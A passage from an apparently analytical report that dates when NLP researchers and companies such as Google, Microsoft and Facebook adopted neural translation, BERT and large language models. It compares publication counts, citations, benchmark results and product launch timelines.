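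Researchers switched quickly for several reasons. The contest gave every team the same data and a public ranking, so teams could see what had won and had a year to copy it. Good software was free, and hardware was cheap enough for a university. The United Nations comparison used Nematus, the same toolkit as Edinburgh. Each model took about eight days to train on a single graphics card, or about sixteen if English was one of its two languages. Edinburgh also kept improving its systems. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports gains of 2.2 to 5 BLEU over that year's baselines and a tie for first place in 11 of 12 directions, among systems trained only on the contest's data.

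Contest teams have more reason than most researchers to adopt whatever won last time, so ordinary research papers from the same conference are a useful check. The 2017 proceedings contain 16 full papers outside the contests. Of these, 12 have "neural machine translation" in the title (75 percent, with a standard error of 11 points), and only one has "statistical machine translation". A title count therefore finds a majority at this venue by September 2017, though only among papers whose titles have to explain what the research is about. At the same meeting, the count found "neural machine translation" in the titles of 7 of the 26 system papers, or 27 percent.

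### "Statistical machine" and "neural machine" in titles

*The State of NLP Literature*, by Saif Mohammad, tracks the same two phrases over a much longer period. It plots the fall of "statistical machine" as "neural machine" rose but gives no yearly values, so the crossing point is impossible to date precisely.

Dates read from the graph are also approximate. It plots how often a phrase occurs relative to all the words or phrases in the year's titles, so the percentages aren't shares of papers. Mohammad plotted a term for a given year only if it had occurred at least ten times in that year and the two before it, so the graph omits the earliest uses of a new phrase. The archive grows sharply in even years, when the LREC conference takes place. LREC had more than 700 papers in 2018, and if a smaller fraction of them than usual concerned translation, both curves would dip without any change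 in method.

The ACL Anthology leaves out some of the most important papers because it does not cover NIPS (now NeurIPS), where Sutskever and colleagues published, or ICLR, where Bahdanau and colleagues did. It does include a 2014 paper by Cho and colleagues that introduced an early encoder-decoder, but they used the network to score phrases for an existing system. A title count therefore treats one of the founding papers of neural translation as statistical, because it is called "Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation".

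Mohammad points out that early authors put "neural" in their titles to stand out, and that by 2019 the word no longer distinguished a paper on language processing. The number of titles containing "neural machine" will therefore eventually fall even if every translation system remains neural. The fall in "statistical machine" is easier to interpret, because authors had little reason to drop the phrase while they still used the method. But we can't tell from it when more than half of them had stopped using the method.

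### The rollout

Le and Schuster (2016) announced the first launch on 27 September 2016 (2016.7) in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. They wrote that Google Neural Machine Translation (GNMT) was handling all Chinese-to-English translations in the mobile and web apps, about 18 million a day. Google Translate offered more than 10,000 language pairs and, according to Schuster's 2017 slides, handled more than a billion translations a day, so the launch covered under 2 percent of its traffic.

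Starting with Chinese was sensible. The old system was at its worst there, and both Google's tests and the United Nations comparison found large gains. Schuster's slides give the later steps:

| Date | Languages added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Chinese to English only | 1 direction |
| November 2016 | 8, to and from English | 8 |
| March 2017 | 7, including Hindi, Russian and Arabic | 15 |
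| April 2017 | 26, mostly European and Indian | 41 |
| June 2017 | 36 | 77 |
| August 2017 | 20 | 97 |

The November step affected the most traffic. Google estimated that those eight languages accounted for more than 35 percent of all queries. The 56 languages that Google added in June and August 2017 make up more than half of the supported languages, but most of them have far fewer users. The halfway point would therefore fall in June 2017 if measured by languages, but several months earlier if measured by translations.

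The slides also give an expected time to launch of three years and an actual time of 13.5 months. Schuster probably meant the launch on 15 November 2016, which came 13.5 months after the end of September 2015. People often apply the figure to the first launch, for Chinese, on 27 September 2016, but that took 12 to 13 months if the project began in September 2015.

Google Translate supported 103 languages, and 97 of them had neural models by August 2017 (2017.6). The other six can't have carried much traffic, so August 2017 is a reasonable date for full replacement, 0.9 years after the first launch. Google's earlier move from rules to statistics took 1.5 years. *Learning from the move to neural machine translation at Google*, the abstract of a 2018 talk by Schuster, describes the replacement of the phrase-based system as complete, so it was finished by 2018 at the latest.

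The engineers could go this fast partly because Wu and colleagues used the same implementation for every language, whereas the old system needed different adjustments for different languages. The slides also describe a single network that translated several language pairs, with a marker in front of each sentence to indicate the target language. It scored 35.1 BLEU on English to Spanish, compared with 34.5 for a dedicated network, and 37.3 on Spanish to English, compared with 38.0. Such models presumably helped with the later batches, because languages with little translated text could share a network with languages that had more.

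### Making the network fast enough

Wu and colleagues write that neural translation had stayed out of products because it was slow, failed on rare words, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. GNMT was a large network, with eight layers of LSTM units in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Training it on WMT's English-to-French data took about six days on 96 graphics processors.

To handle rare words, Google borrowed a method from its Japanese and Korean speech recognition. A program picks common fragments, called "wordpieces", from the training data. It keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of at most 32,000 pieces can spell almost any word, even though Google's data contained about 100 million distinct words. A network that worked letter by letter could also handle any word, but it took 1.05 seconds per sentence on ordinary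 processors, compared with 0.21 seconds for wordpieces. To reduce omissions, the decoder lowered the score of any translation that gave little attention to some source words.

Speed was the remaining obstacle. According to Schuster, the team cut the time to translate a sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months, through better algorithms and a new chip, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). Google designed the TPU to multiply large tables of low-precision numbers.

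Most computers store a network's weights as 32-bit numbers. Google's engineers rounded them to 8 bits, using one scale factor for each row i of a weight table W:

s_i = max |W(i, j)|

Q(i, j) = round(127 × W(i, j) / s_i)

Every weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127. A row whose largest weight is 0.5 stores a weight of 0.1 as 25, which converts back to 0.098. Google's speech engineers had also stored weights less precisely, but in a deep LSTM network the errors add up from layer to layer and from word to word. So during training the team kept the network's running totals within limits that it gradually narrowed from ±8 to ±1. It stored those totals in 16 bits.

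Wu and colleagues timed the result on 6,003 sentences from WMT's English-to-French data:

| Hardware | Total time | Time per sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors (88 cores) | 1,322 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 31.20 |
| The same machine with a graphics processor | 3,028 seconds | 0.50 seconds | 31.20 |
| The same machine with a TPU, mostly 8-bit | 384 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 31.21 |

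Rounding the weights didn't lower the BLEU score. The GPU was slower than the CPUs because the decoder had to move data back and forth at every word, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program didn't make full use of the GPU. The comparison therefore doesn't show that TPUs were that much better than GPUs in general.

Schuster's slides put the service's volume at 140 billion words a day, or about 7 billion sentences at 20 words each. By a rough calculation from the measured speeds, handling that volume would take about 5,200 machines with TPUs or 17,800 without them, if they all ran nonstop. The Chinese-to-English traffic, at the same average length, would need only about 320 machines without TPUs. Google could probably have afforded the first launch on ordinary processors, but the full replacement would have been much more expensive.

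### "60 percent" and "55 to 85 percent" fewer errors

The abstract of Google's paper reports 60 percent fewer translation errors on average, while the launch post reports a reduction of "more than 55%-85%". Both figures come from the same experiment. For each of six translation directions, raters fluent in both languages scored 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. They saw the old system's translation, GNMT's and a human's side by side, and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

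| Direction | Phrase-based | GNMT | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
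| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The "relative improvement" that Wu and colleagues report matches the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that GNMT closed. Nobody counted errors to get it. For Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.694, GNMT 4.263 and the human translators 4.636, so GNMT closed 60 percent of the gap. The six values run from 58 to 87 percent, and rounding both ends down to a multiple of five gives the post's 55 to 85.

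The 60 percent figure is harder to derive. The plain average of the six values is 69 percent, and dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 67 percent. Sixty may have started as a cautious round figure, and it fairly describes the weakest results, the two Chinese directions, which come out at about that level.

The size of the improvement depends more on how errors are defined than on rounding. Counting any shortfall from a perfect score as error, GNMT removed about a third of the errors, between 25 and 49 percent depending on the translation direction. Google's measure instead treats the human score as the best possible, although raters gave human translations only 4.6 to 5.5 out of 6. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous sentences and partly to raters who did not always fully understand the source text.

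The improvement was still large by the standards of the product. In Schuster's slides, a gain of 0.1 points counts as significant enough to launch, and translations into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish improved by 0.6 to 1.5. People seem to have noticed, since the slides also report that daily translations between English and Korean on Android phones rose 75 percent over six months, though there is no comparison group to show how much of that rise came from better quality.

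The test used single sentences, mostly simple ones, so it is weak evidence of quality on difficult texts or whole documents. At the end of 2017, GNMT still cut off some sentences early and turned "5 days ago" into "6 days ago" in Korean. Given the input "xxx", it produced the Chinese name of the Oxford dictionary. Neural systems' mistakes are often fluent, which makes them harder to spot than the clumsy text that phrase-based systems tend to produce when they fail.

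Automatic scores could also mislead. Google's team tried an extra round of training that rewarded the network for a score similar to BLEU. On English to French, this raised the BLEU score of eight combined networks from 40.35 to 41.16, but their human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left the extra training out of the production system.

### Other companies

According to Slator, a news site for the translation business, Cho, who had helped to introduce attention, told an industry audience that Google's September 2016 launch was the first big commercial announcement of neural translation. Baidu, the Chinese search company, may have launched earlier. It says its online translator began using a neural system in May 2015. The date comes from the company's own statements, which don't establish how much of the traffic the network handled. If it is right, neural translation first launched 16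 months before Google's version and more than a year before the new method won at WMT, so the method's result-to-launch lag would be −1.2 years instead of the 0.1 years for Google.

Other companies followed within about a year. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) came out in October, less than a month after Google's first launch. Google had used Systran's rule-based software until 2007. Microsoft announced neural translation for about ten languages in November 2016, the same day Google launched it for eight.

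Facebook took longer but gave an unusually clear date for the end of its old system. In August 2017 it announced that neural networks now powered all its translations, which covered more than 2,000 translation directions and 4.5 billion translations a day. Google's last big batch of languages came the same month.

These dates are close together, which supports the idea that published research determined how quickly companies switched. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had different products and hardware, yet all three were using neural translation one to three years after the September 2014 papers. Their announcements were not entirely independent, since each company had a reason to hurry once a rival had launched.

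### From GNMT to the Transformer

A newer design soon replaced GNMT's in research. In June 2017, before the rollout was over, Google researchers published the Transformer, which drops the recurrent LSTM layers and uses attention in every layer of the network. An LSTM has to process a sentence word by word, but a Transformer's encoder processes all the words at once, so it trains faster on parallel hardware. One Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on WMT's 2014 English-to-German test, compared with 26.3 for a combination of eight GNMT networks.

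Researchers switched quickly. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, describe 103 entries from 32 institutions. Seven of the first ten teams in their alphabetical list used a Transformer in at least one system, so the majority date for Transformers at WMT is very probably October 2018 (2018.8) or earlier. The University of Helsinki entered two Transformers, a rule-based program and its statistical system from 2016, which it had not retrained and included only as a baseline for a test of Finnish grammar. A keyword search would count that paper under three methods.

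Google's product changed later. In June 2020 (2020.4) the company announced it had replaced GNMT with a hybrid that used a Transformer encoder to process the source sentence and a recurrent decoder to produce the translation. Google's engineers had found that most of the quality gain came from the encoder, and that a recurrent decoder ran much faster. A Transformer decoder produces one word at a time, and at each step it must attend to every word it has already produced.

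The result-to-launch lag was at most 3.0 years. Researchers switched before Google this time, and the majority-to-launch lag could have been as long as 1.6 years. The system Google replaced in 2016 was clearly worse than the new one, but by 2020 Google already had a good neural system, and it adopted only the half of the new design that was fast enough to use in its product.

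## Language understanding and BERT in Google Search

Besides translation, researchers at the ACL conferences work on dozens of tasks, such as answering questions, judging whether a review is favourable and finding the names of people and places in a text. They switched methods for these tasks twice in about ten years. They moved from hand-made features to neural networks between roughly 2013 and 2017, and from 2018 they moved to pretrained language models, which are networks already trained on large amounts of text. Google started using one of these, BERT, in its search engine in October 2019.

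### From features to word vectors

To find names in a text, a researcher in 2010 would typically have listed features to check for each word, such as whether it started with a capital letter, came after "Mr" or appeared on a list of cities. A learning algorithm such as a support vector machine then worked out how much weight to give each feature. Each word was also a separate feature, so training examples containing "aunt" did not help a program handle "niece".

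Word vectors fix this by representing each word as a row of a few hundred numbers, which a program learns from unlabelled text. In one version of word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, the program guesses a missing word from its neighbours. It averages the neighbours' vectors to get a vector h, then gives each word j in the vocabulary the probability

p(j) = exp(w_j · h) / Σ exp(w_i · h)

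Here w_j is a second vector for word j, and w_j · h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the vectors until the missing words get high probabilities. "Aunt" and "niece" tend to appear near the same words, so they end up with similar vectors.

Researchers could feed word vectors into a deep network or add them to the features of an older system. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, part of a 2015 address as president of the ACL, Manning thought most of the gains so far had come from the vectors and not from deep networks. Manning called 2015 the year when "the full force of the tsunami" hit the field's main conferences, but noted that many papers using word vectors did not build deep learning models. The improvements in language processing were also smaller than the error cuts of 25 or 50 percent seen in speech and vision.

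Manning's date is a leading researcher's judgement, made while the change was happening. It is good evidence that deep learning was widespread at the 2015 conferences, but not that most papers used it. Any estimate for that year also depends on whether using word vectors counts as deep learning. If 25 of 100 papers train a deep network and another 30 only feed word vectors into an older classifier, the share is 25 percent without the second group and 55 percent with it.

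### Dating the neural majority

*Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) contains the most direct count. It charts the percentage of long papers on deep learning at ACL, EMNLP and two sister conferences over six years. The chart has no listed values and no accompanying explanation of how the papers were classified. Readers can use it to confirm the rise, but not to calculate exactly when deep learning papers became the majority.

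Wysocki, Florea and colleagues (2021), in *Architectures of Meaning*, give more detail for SemEval, a yearly set of contests on interpreting the meaning of text. They searched the system descriptions in papers from 2012 to 2019 for 151 components, such as "SVM" (support vector machine) and "LSTM". Limiting the search to those sections should exclude many mentions of other people's methods. LSTMs and word vectors became steadily more common. The share of papers that reduced words to their dictionary forms, a standard step in feature-based systems, fell by about five percentage points a year.

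Wysocki and colleagues also ranked the pairs of components that appeared together unusually often. Before 2016 the top pairs were a mixture, and from 2016 most were parts of deep learning systems. Support vector machines were among the ten most common components in both 2013 and 2019, and their share hardly changed, so an analyst who tracked only that older method would conclude that no switch had happened. The program's precision was 0.67 on 100 hand-labelled papers, which means about a third of the components it found were wrong. The mix of contests also moved towards sentiment analysis, which may account for some of the changes.

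Citations give separate evidence of the change. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology. The share of citations to work at least ten years old reached about 30 percent in 2014, then fell to about 17.5 percent in 2021, its lowest level since at least 1990. They attribute the fall largely to deep learning. The field's rapid growth also gave researchers more recent papers to cite, but the field was already growing before 2014, when the share of old citations was rising. A change of method therefore explains the turning point better than growth alone.

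Together, these sources suggest that neural methods became the majority between the summers of 2015 and 2017. Searching full texts for "neural network" would give a much later date, because the phrase still appeared in fewer than half of the papers in the NLP4NLP+5 corpus in 2020.

### Why there is no single decisive result

The starting date is even less certain, because there are at least three candidates:

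| Candidate | Why it might count | Lag to neural majority (2015.5 to 2017.5) | Lag to deep learning in Google Search (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston, July 2008 | One network for several language tasks, with word vectors learned in advance | 7.0 to 9.0 years | About 7 years |
| word2vec, January 2013 | Good word vectors, cheap to compute | 2.5 to 4.5 years | About 2.5 years |
| Sequence-to-sequence translation, September 2014 | One network for the whole of translation | 0.8 to 2.8 years | About 1 year |

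Young and colleagues credit Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston with first showing that word vectors learned in advance are useful. Collobert, Weston and others later found that a simple network beat most of the best systems at tagging parts of speech, finding names and labelling who did what to whom. Of the three, this result came closest to a clear win on accepted tests. But the network's advantage was small, and deep learning took years to dominate the conferences.

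Word2vec was a tool for other systems, so it did not win at any of the field's main tasks, though Young and colleagues credit it with the "immense popularization" of word vectors. The 2014 translation network scored below the best phrase-based system, and translation is only one task. As with the statistical switch in the 1990s, each task had its own tests, so the lag measured for the whole field depends mostly on which of these results the analyst chooses.

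Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company that its search engine began using deep learning in 2015 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The first such system was RankBrain, a fairly simple network that adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. Deep learning therefore reached Google's search users at about the time it was taking over the conferences.

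### How researchers describe the switches

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 language researchers about changes in their field. The interviews averaged 58 minutes and took place between November 2022 and May 2023. About 69 percent of the researchers worked in universities and the rest in industry. Gururaja and colleagues chose some of them for variety in seniority and subject, then asked them to suggest others. After each interview, a team member who had not been present labelled the themes, and the team revised the list of labels every week.

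The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, researchers rush to try the new method on every task and benchmark they can find. Gururaja and colleagues call this the "exploit" phase. One interviewee who had worked in computer vision compared the rush after BERT to the one after AlexNet. When the easy improvements run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws and to new designs, the "explore" phase, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

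This account could explain why paper shares rise so steeply. Applying a new method to an old task is a quick and fairly safe way to publish, and interviewees described doing it early in their careers to offset riskier projects. A rising share therefore reflects both the method's usefulness and how easy it is to write papers about it.

Interviewees also pointed to software. They used to write most of their code from scratch, and one recalled spending about 90 percent of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Free toolkits such as PyTorch then made neural networks much easier to build. Gururaja and colleagues call this a "software lottery", in which methods spread partly because the common tools support them. Interviewees said new students now need a few weeks to get started, down from six months.

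The sample was small and drew heavily on North American institutions. Everyone in it had published at least three papers, so it excluded people who had left the field early, perhaps because of these changes. The interviews began in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants may have remembered earlier changes as more abrupt than they were. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers switched than of when. Gururaja and colleagues used counts from the ACL Anthology to check the timing.

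### What BERT does

Word2vec gives each word one vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which is the encoder half of a Transformer, calculates a new vector for each word from the whole sentence. Jacob Devlin and three Google colleagues published it in October 2018.

Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The training program picked 15 percent of the words, hid most of them, and had the network guess them from the words on both sides. In "She paid the money into her ___ account", the words on either side point to "bank". BERT is a language model in a looser sense than IBM's, which predicted each word only from those before it. BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the original text.

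Researchers can then adapt the network to a task with a small change, called fine-tuning. To sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, they take the vector h that BERT produces for the whole text, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version, and add one new layer:

p(c) = exp(W_c · h) / Σ exp(W_k · h)

W_c is a row of weights for category c. With two categories, the new layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT. The program starts with random values for the new weights, then adjusts both these and BERT's weights using a few thousand labelled reviews. Switching to another task mostly means replacing this last layer.

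Google published the code and trained weights within weeks of the paper. Training BERT from scratch took days on dozens of Google's TPU chips, but fine-tuning it took a few hours on one graphics card. Hugging Face soon released a PyTorch version, so researchers could often replace the word vectors in an existing program with BERT by changing a few lines of code.

The gains were also large, and they came on several tests at once:

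| Test | Earlier best | BERT | Share of the gap to 100 that BERT closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, an average over nine tasks | 72.8 | 80.5 | 28% |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 82.1 | 86.7 | 26% |
| SQuAD 1.1, finding answers in a text | 91.7 | 93.2 | 18% |
| SQuAD 2.0, the same with some unanswerable questions | 78.0 | 83.1 | 23% |

On two of the four tests, BERT closed more than a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, the kind of gain that Manning had found missing in 2015. The earlier best on GLUE and MultiNLI was a pretrained network that OpenAI published in June 2018, so these two rows compare one pretrained model with another. In February 2018, the Allen Institute for AI had published ELMo, which used pretrained LSTMs to produce word vectors that depend on context and improved results on six tasks. A study of pretrained models in general could reasonably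 start with ELMo, which would add about 0.7 years to every lag. BERT is the better choice here because it beat earlier results by a wide margin on several accepted tests, and because Google used BERT itself in its search engine.

### BERT's share of papers

Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7 percent of papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT in 2021. They also plotted the shares for 2019 and 2020 but gave no figures for those years. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20 percent of the Anthology's papers in a single year: the original Transformer paper, with 27 percent in 2021, and GloVe, a rival to word2vec, with 21 percent in 2019. No paper from the first neural wave came close to BERT's share, which again suggests that this wave had no single starting point.

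Counting citations overstates how many papers used BERT, while counting abstracts understates it. D3 lists 90 papers from the 2021 ACL conference with "bert" in the abstract, equal to about 13 percent of the roughly 700 papers the main conference accepted. The true share probably lay between 13 and 47 percent, so BERT alone may never have reached a majority. Pretrained models as a group may well have, since many papers used relatives of BERT, such as RoBERTa or multilingual versions.

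Counting citations of a landmark paper can understate how widely its method has spread. BERT is a Transformer, but at least 19 percent of the 2021 papers cited BERT without citing the Transformer paper.

Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing*, tracked terms at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL from 2000 to 2022. Their program extracted the names of methods, datasets, metrics and tools from full texts, then connected two terms whenever the same paper mentioned both. A term's weight w is the sum, over all the terms it is connected to, of the number of papers that mention both. Its score is

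z = (w − mean of all weights) / standard deviation of the weights

BERT first appeared in 2019 with a score of 14.4, peaked at 43.3 in 2021 and dipped slightly in 2022. LSTMs and convolutional networks rose until 2018 or 2019 and then declined. This order of events is convincing, but the scores don't measure each method's share of papers. A term's maximum score is the square root of N − 1, where N is the number of terms in the network. The number of new terms more than doubled from 1,342 in 2017 to 3,224 in 2018, so a score of 43 in 2021 is not directly comparable with one from 2010.

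Zhang and colleagues also conclude that researchers are adopting new technologies faster than ever. Terms that first appeared between 2001 and 2003 took 12.0 years on average to pass a score of 2.5, while those from 2019 to 2021 took 2.4 years. Much of that difference arises because the averages include only terms that passed 2.5 by 2022, which leaves out slower recent terms. With the year of first appearance counted as year one, a term from 2021 could take at most two years, while one from 2001 could take 22.

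Dating errors probably exaggerate the trend further. The program dates "attention mechanism" to between 2004 and 2006, about a decade before Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it for translation, and "GLUE" to between 2010 and 2012, although the benchmark was released in 2018. Such errors make the older terms seem slower to catch on. BERT certainly caught on fast, but a fair test of acceleration would give every term the same number of years to catch on.

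### From one search in ten to almost every English query

Google announced in October 2019, in *Understanding searches better than ever before*, that it was using BERT in its search engine. It said the older system had trouble with small words. For "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", that system returned pages about US citizens travelling to Brazil, because it missed the importance of "to". With BERT, Google returned pages for Brazilians going to the United States. BERT still made mistakes. When asked which state is south of Nebraska, it gave a community called South Nebraska as its best guess.

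On 25 October 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results* (Abril, 2019) reported that Google was phasing in BERT for English searches in the United States. Google said BERT would help with one in ten of these searches. Google also used BERT to choose featured snippets, the short extracts that appear above the ordinary results, in about two dozen countries.

Google extended BERT to more than 70 languages that December. Until then, it had used BERT in languages other than English only for featured snippets, according to Search Engine Land's *BERT is rolling out to Google search in over 70 languages*. In October 2020, Google announced that BERT was "now used in almost every query in English" (Google, 2020).

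Microsoft seems to have switched before Google. In November 2019, a few weeks after Google's announcement, it said that its search engine, Bing, had been using large Transformer models since April. It also said that Bing was running BERT more than a million times a second, on over 2,000 machines with graphics processors. Like Baidu's claim about neural translation, the April date comes from the company's own later account. If that date is right, Bing's users had the new method before Devlin and colleagues presented their paper at the NAACL conference in June 2019. This was possible because the paper and the weights were already online.

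Counting from the October 2018 paper (2018.8) gives these lags:

| Event | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Bing uses large Transformer models | April 2019 (2019.3) | 0.5 years |
| First launch in Google Search | October 2019 (2019.8) | 1.0 years |
| Google extends BERT to over 70 languages | December 2019 (2019.9) | 1.1 years |
| Google uses BERT in almost every English query | October 2020 (2020.8) | 2.0 years |

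The date when most researchers had switched is less certain. If citing BERT stands in for using it, the share of Anthology papers using it was still below 50 percent in mid-2021. That puts the majority at least 2.7 years after the BERT result and at least 1.7 years after Google's first launch. The Anthology also includes workshops and smaller conferences, and pretrained models of all kinds may have passed 50 percent at ACL and EMNLP a year or so earlier. Even then, Google's launch would have come before the majority.

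### What "used in a query" means

Google's 2019 and 2020 figures for BERT's use in Search may not measure the same thing. In 2019, Google wrote that BERT would help it "better understand" one search in ten, which could mean the searches where BERT noticeably changed the results. In 2020, it wrote that BERT was used in "almost every query", which could include searches where BERT ran but changed nothing. Schwartz, in *Google launched DeepRank in October 2019*, treats the two figures as one series, but some of the increase may come from the change in wording.

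Schwartz also reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed DeepRank was the internal code name for the BERT launch. Schwartz traces the name to a 2017 Google paper, but this is probably a mistake. The well-known 2017 paper "DeepRank" is by Liang Pang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It predates BERT and describes a different kind of network. Treating that paper as the start of Google's project would roughly double the measured lag to launch.

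In testimony to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak described how Google uses DeepRank. Google keeps an index that lists the pages containing each word. For each query, it combines the lists for the query's words until it has tens of thousands of pages. It then uses traditional signals, such as where users clicked in the past and how other pages link to a page, to cut these to several hundred. Deep learning models adjust the scores of this smaller set, and DeepRank is Google's name for BERT at this stage. Another model, RankEmbed, retrieves a few pages that the word lists missed, and Google later added BERT to it.

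BERT can therefore run on almost every English query but affect only part of the ranking. If the earlier stages leave out the best page, DeepRank usually doesn't score it. Running the model on every page would also be too slow, because users expect results in under a second. For BERT's 2019 launch, Google used its TPU chips to serve search results for the first time.

According to a 2019 Google presentation that the government's lawyers showed in court, DeepRank would not replace RankBrain because the two had complementary strengths. The presentation also gave a reason for not using deep learning for all of ranking: the models were still a "black box". Nayak agreed that relying entirely on such systems would make search very hard to control, but added that DeepRank was taking over more of RankBrain's work.

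Google still used the older methods five years after the launch. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim said that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank was "hand-crafted". For most of these signals, engineers fit a curve to data such as clicks and ratings by human judges, then adjust it by hand. They prefer this because they can see what to fix when something goes wrong. "Hand-crafted" here therefore includes statistical methods as well as hand-written rules.

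Google had a reason to stress this work, because the court was considering whether to make it share search data with competitors, and Kim argued that competitors could use the data to copy the signals. But Nayak had said much the same before the trial, in a 2021 blog post where he wrote that search relied on hundreds of algorithms and models, none of which depended on a single large model.

By this evidence, Google had not fully replaced its older methods by early 2025, 6.3 years after the BERT paper. The "almost every query" date shows how widely Google used the new method, not when it stopped using the old ones. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak described a system that still combined more than 100 raw signals. Google had found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals,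 and that combining the two worked better. But Nayak also said that Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up", with large language models in a more prominent role.

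## Large language models in place of task-specific models

BERT gave researchers one pretrained network to start from, but they still had to fine-tune a separate copy for each task. A company that wanted to sort reviews and answer questions ran two models, each trained on its own labelled examples. A large language model (LLM) does both jobs with one set of weights, and the user describes the task in words. ChatGPT, the best-known product built this way, reached the public before most language researchers had switched to LLMs. Established translation products and voice assistants switched after the researchers did.

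### Describing the task in the prompt

An LLM continues a text, called the prompt, one word or word fragment at a time, just as a neural translation system produces its output. A translation system's input is always a sentence to translate, but a prompt can be any text, including an instruction such as "Translate into French", a few solved examples, or a list of commands the model may use. Users can therefore give the model a new task by changing the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

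Large language models (LLMs) save much of the work of building a voice assistant. In the older design, a speech recogniser turned the request into text. One classifier chose an intent, such as setting a timer, and another picked out the details, such as "ten minutes". An ordinary program then carried out the command. Engineers had to define every intent in advance and collect examples of how people phrase it. An LLM reads the request along with a description of the available commands and writes the matching command, even for phrasings that nobody collected.

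Research on single tasks has shrunk too. For *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite the abstracts of EMNLP papers as short statements of what each paper contributed, then grouped the statements into topics. Three of the researchers checked 136 statements, and each judged at least 90 percent sound. Parsing featured in 5.1 percent of papers in 2020, 1.6 percent in 2022 and 0.1 percent in 2025. Translation, dialogue and question answering also lost ground. But 70 percent of the fall in parsing came by the 2022 meeting, whose papers were finished months before ChatGPT launched. Pretrained models like BERT, which can often do without a parser, are a likelier cause of that early decline.

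### GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT as starting dates

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT. OpenAI's researchers put a few solved examples in each prompt, without changing the weights, and compared the answers with those of the best specialised systems. GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, compared with 68.0 percent for the best earlier system. Specialised models still beat it on many tests. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model, and its English-to-French translations scored 32.6 BLEU, compared with 45.6 for the best specialised system.

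GPT-3 was also poor at following instructions, because it had learned only to continue text. A prompt asking for a summary might produce a list of similar requests. Instruction tuning fixes this with further training. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022 (2022.2), about 40 people wrote good answers to sample prompts and ranked answers that the model had produced. A second network learned to give each answer a score r that predicted the rankings:

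P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores. In its tests, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 models fine-tuned on large collections of labelled tasks nearly 80 percent of the time. Those fine-tuned models were the closest in the experiment to the old method. OpenAI hired the judges and took most of the prompts from its own customers, so this was not a test that the field had agreed on.

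OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (2022.9) without a paper or benchmark scores. Choosing it as the decisive result would make the result and the first launch the same event, so the result-to-launch lag would be zero by construction.

None of the three fully meets the definition of a decisive result. InstructGPT is the most defensible choice because it was the first to combine one general model, plain instructions and a large measured win. An analyst studying a single task could instead use a result from that task's own test. For example, LLMs took first place in most translation directions at WMT in November 2024, more than two and a half years after InstructGPT.

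### When LLM papers became the majority

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from the main conferences of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, excluding reference lists, for "language model", "LLM" or "PLM" (pretrained language model).

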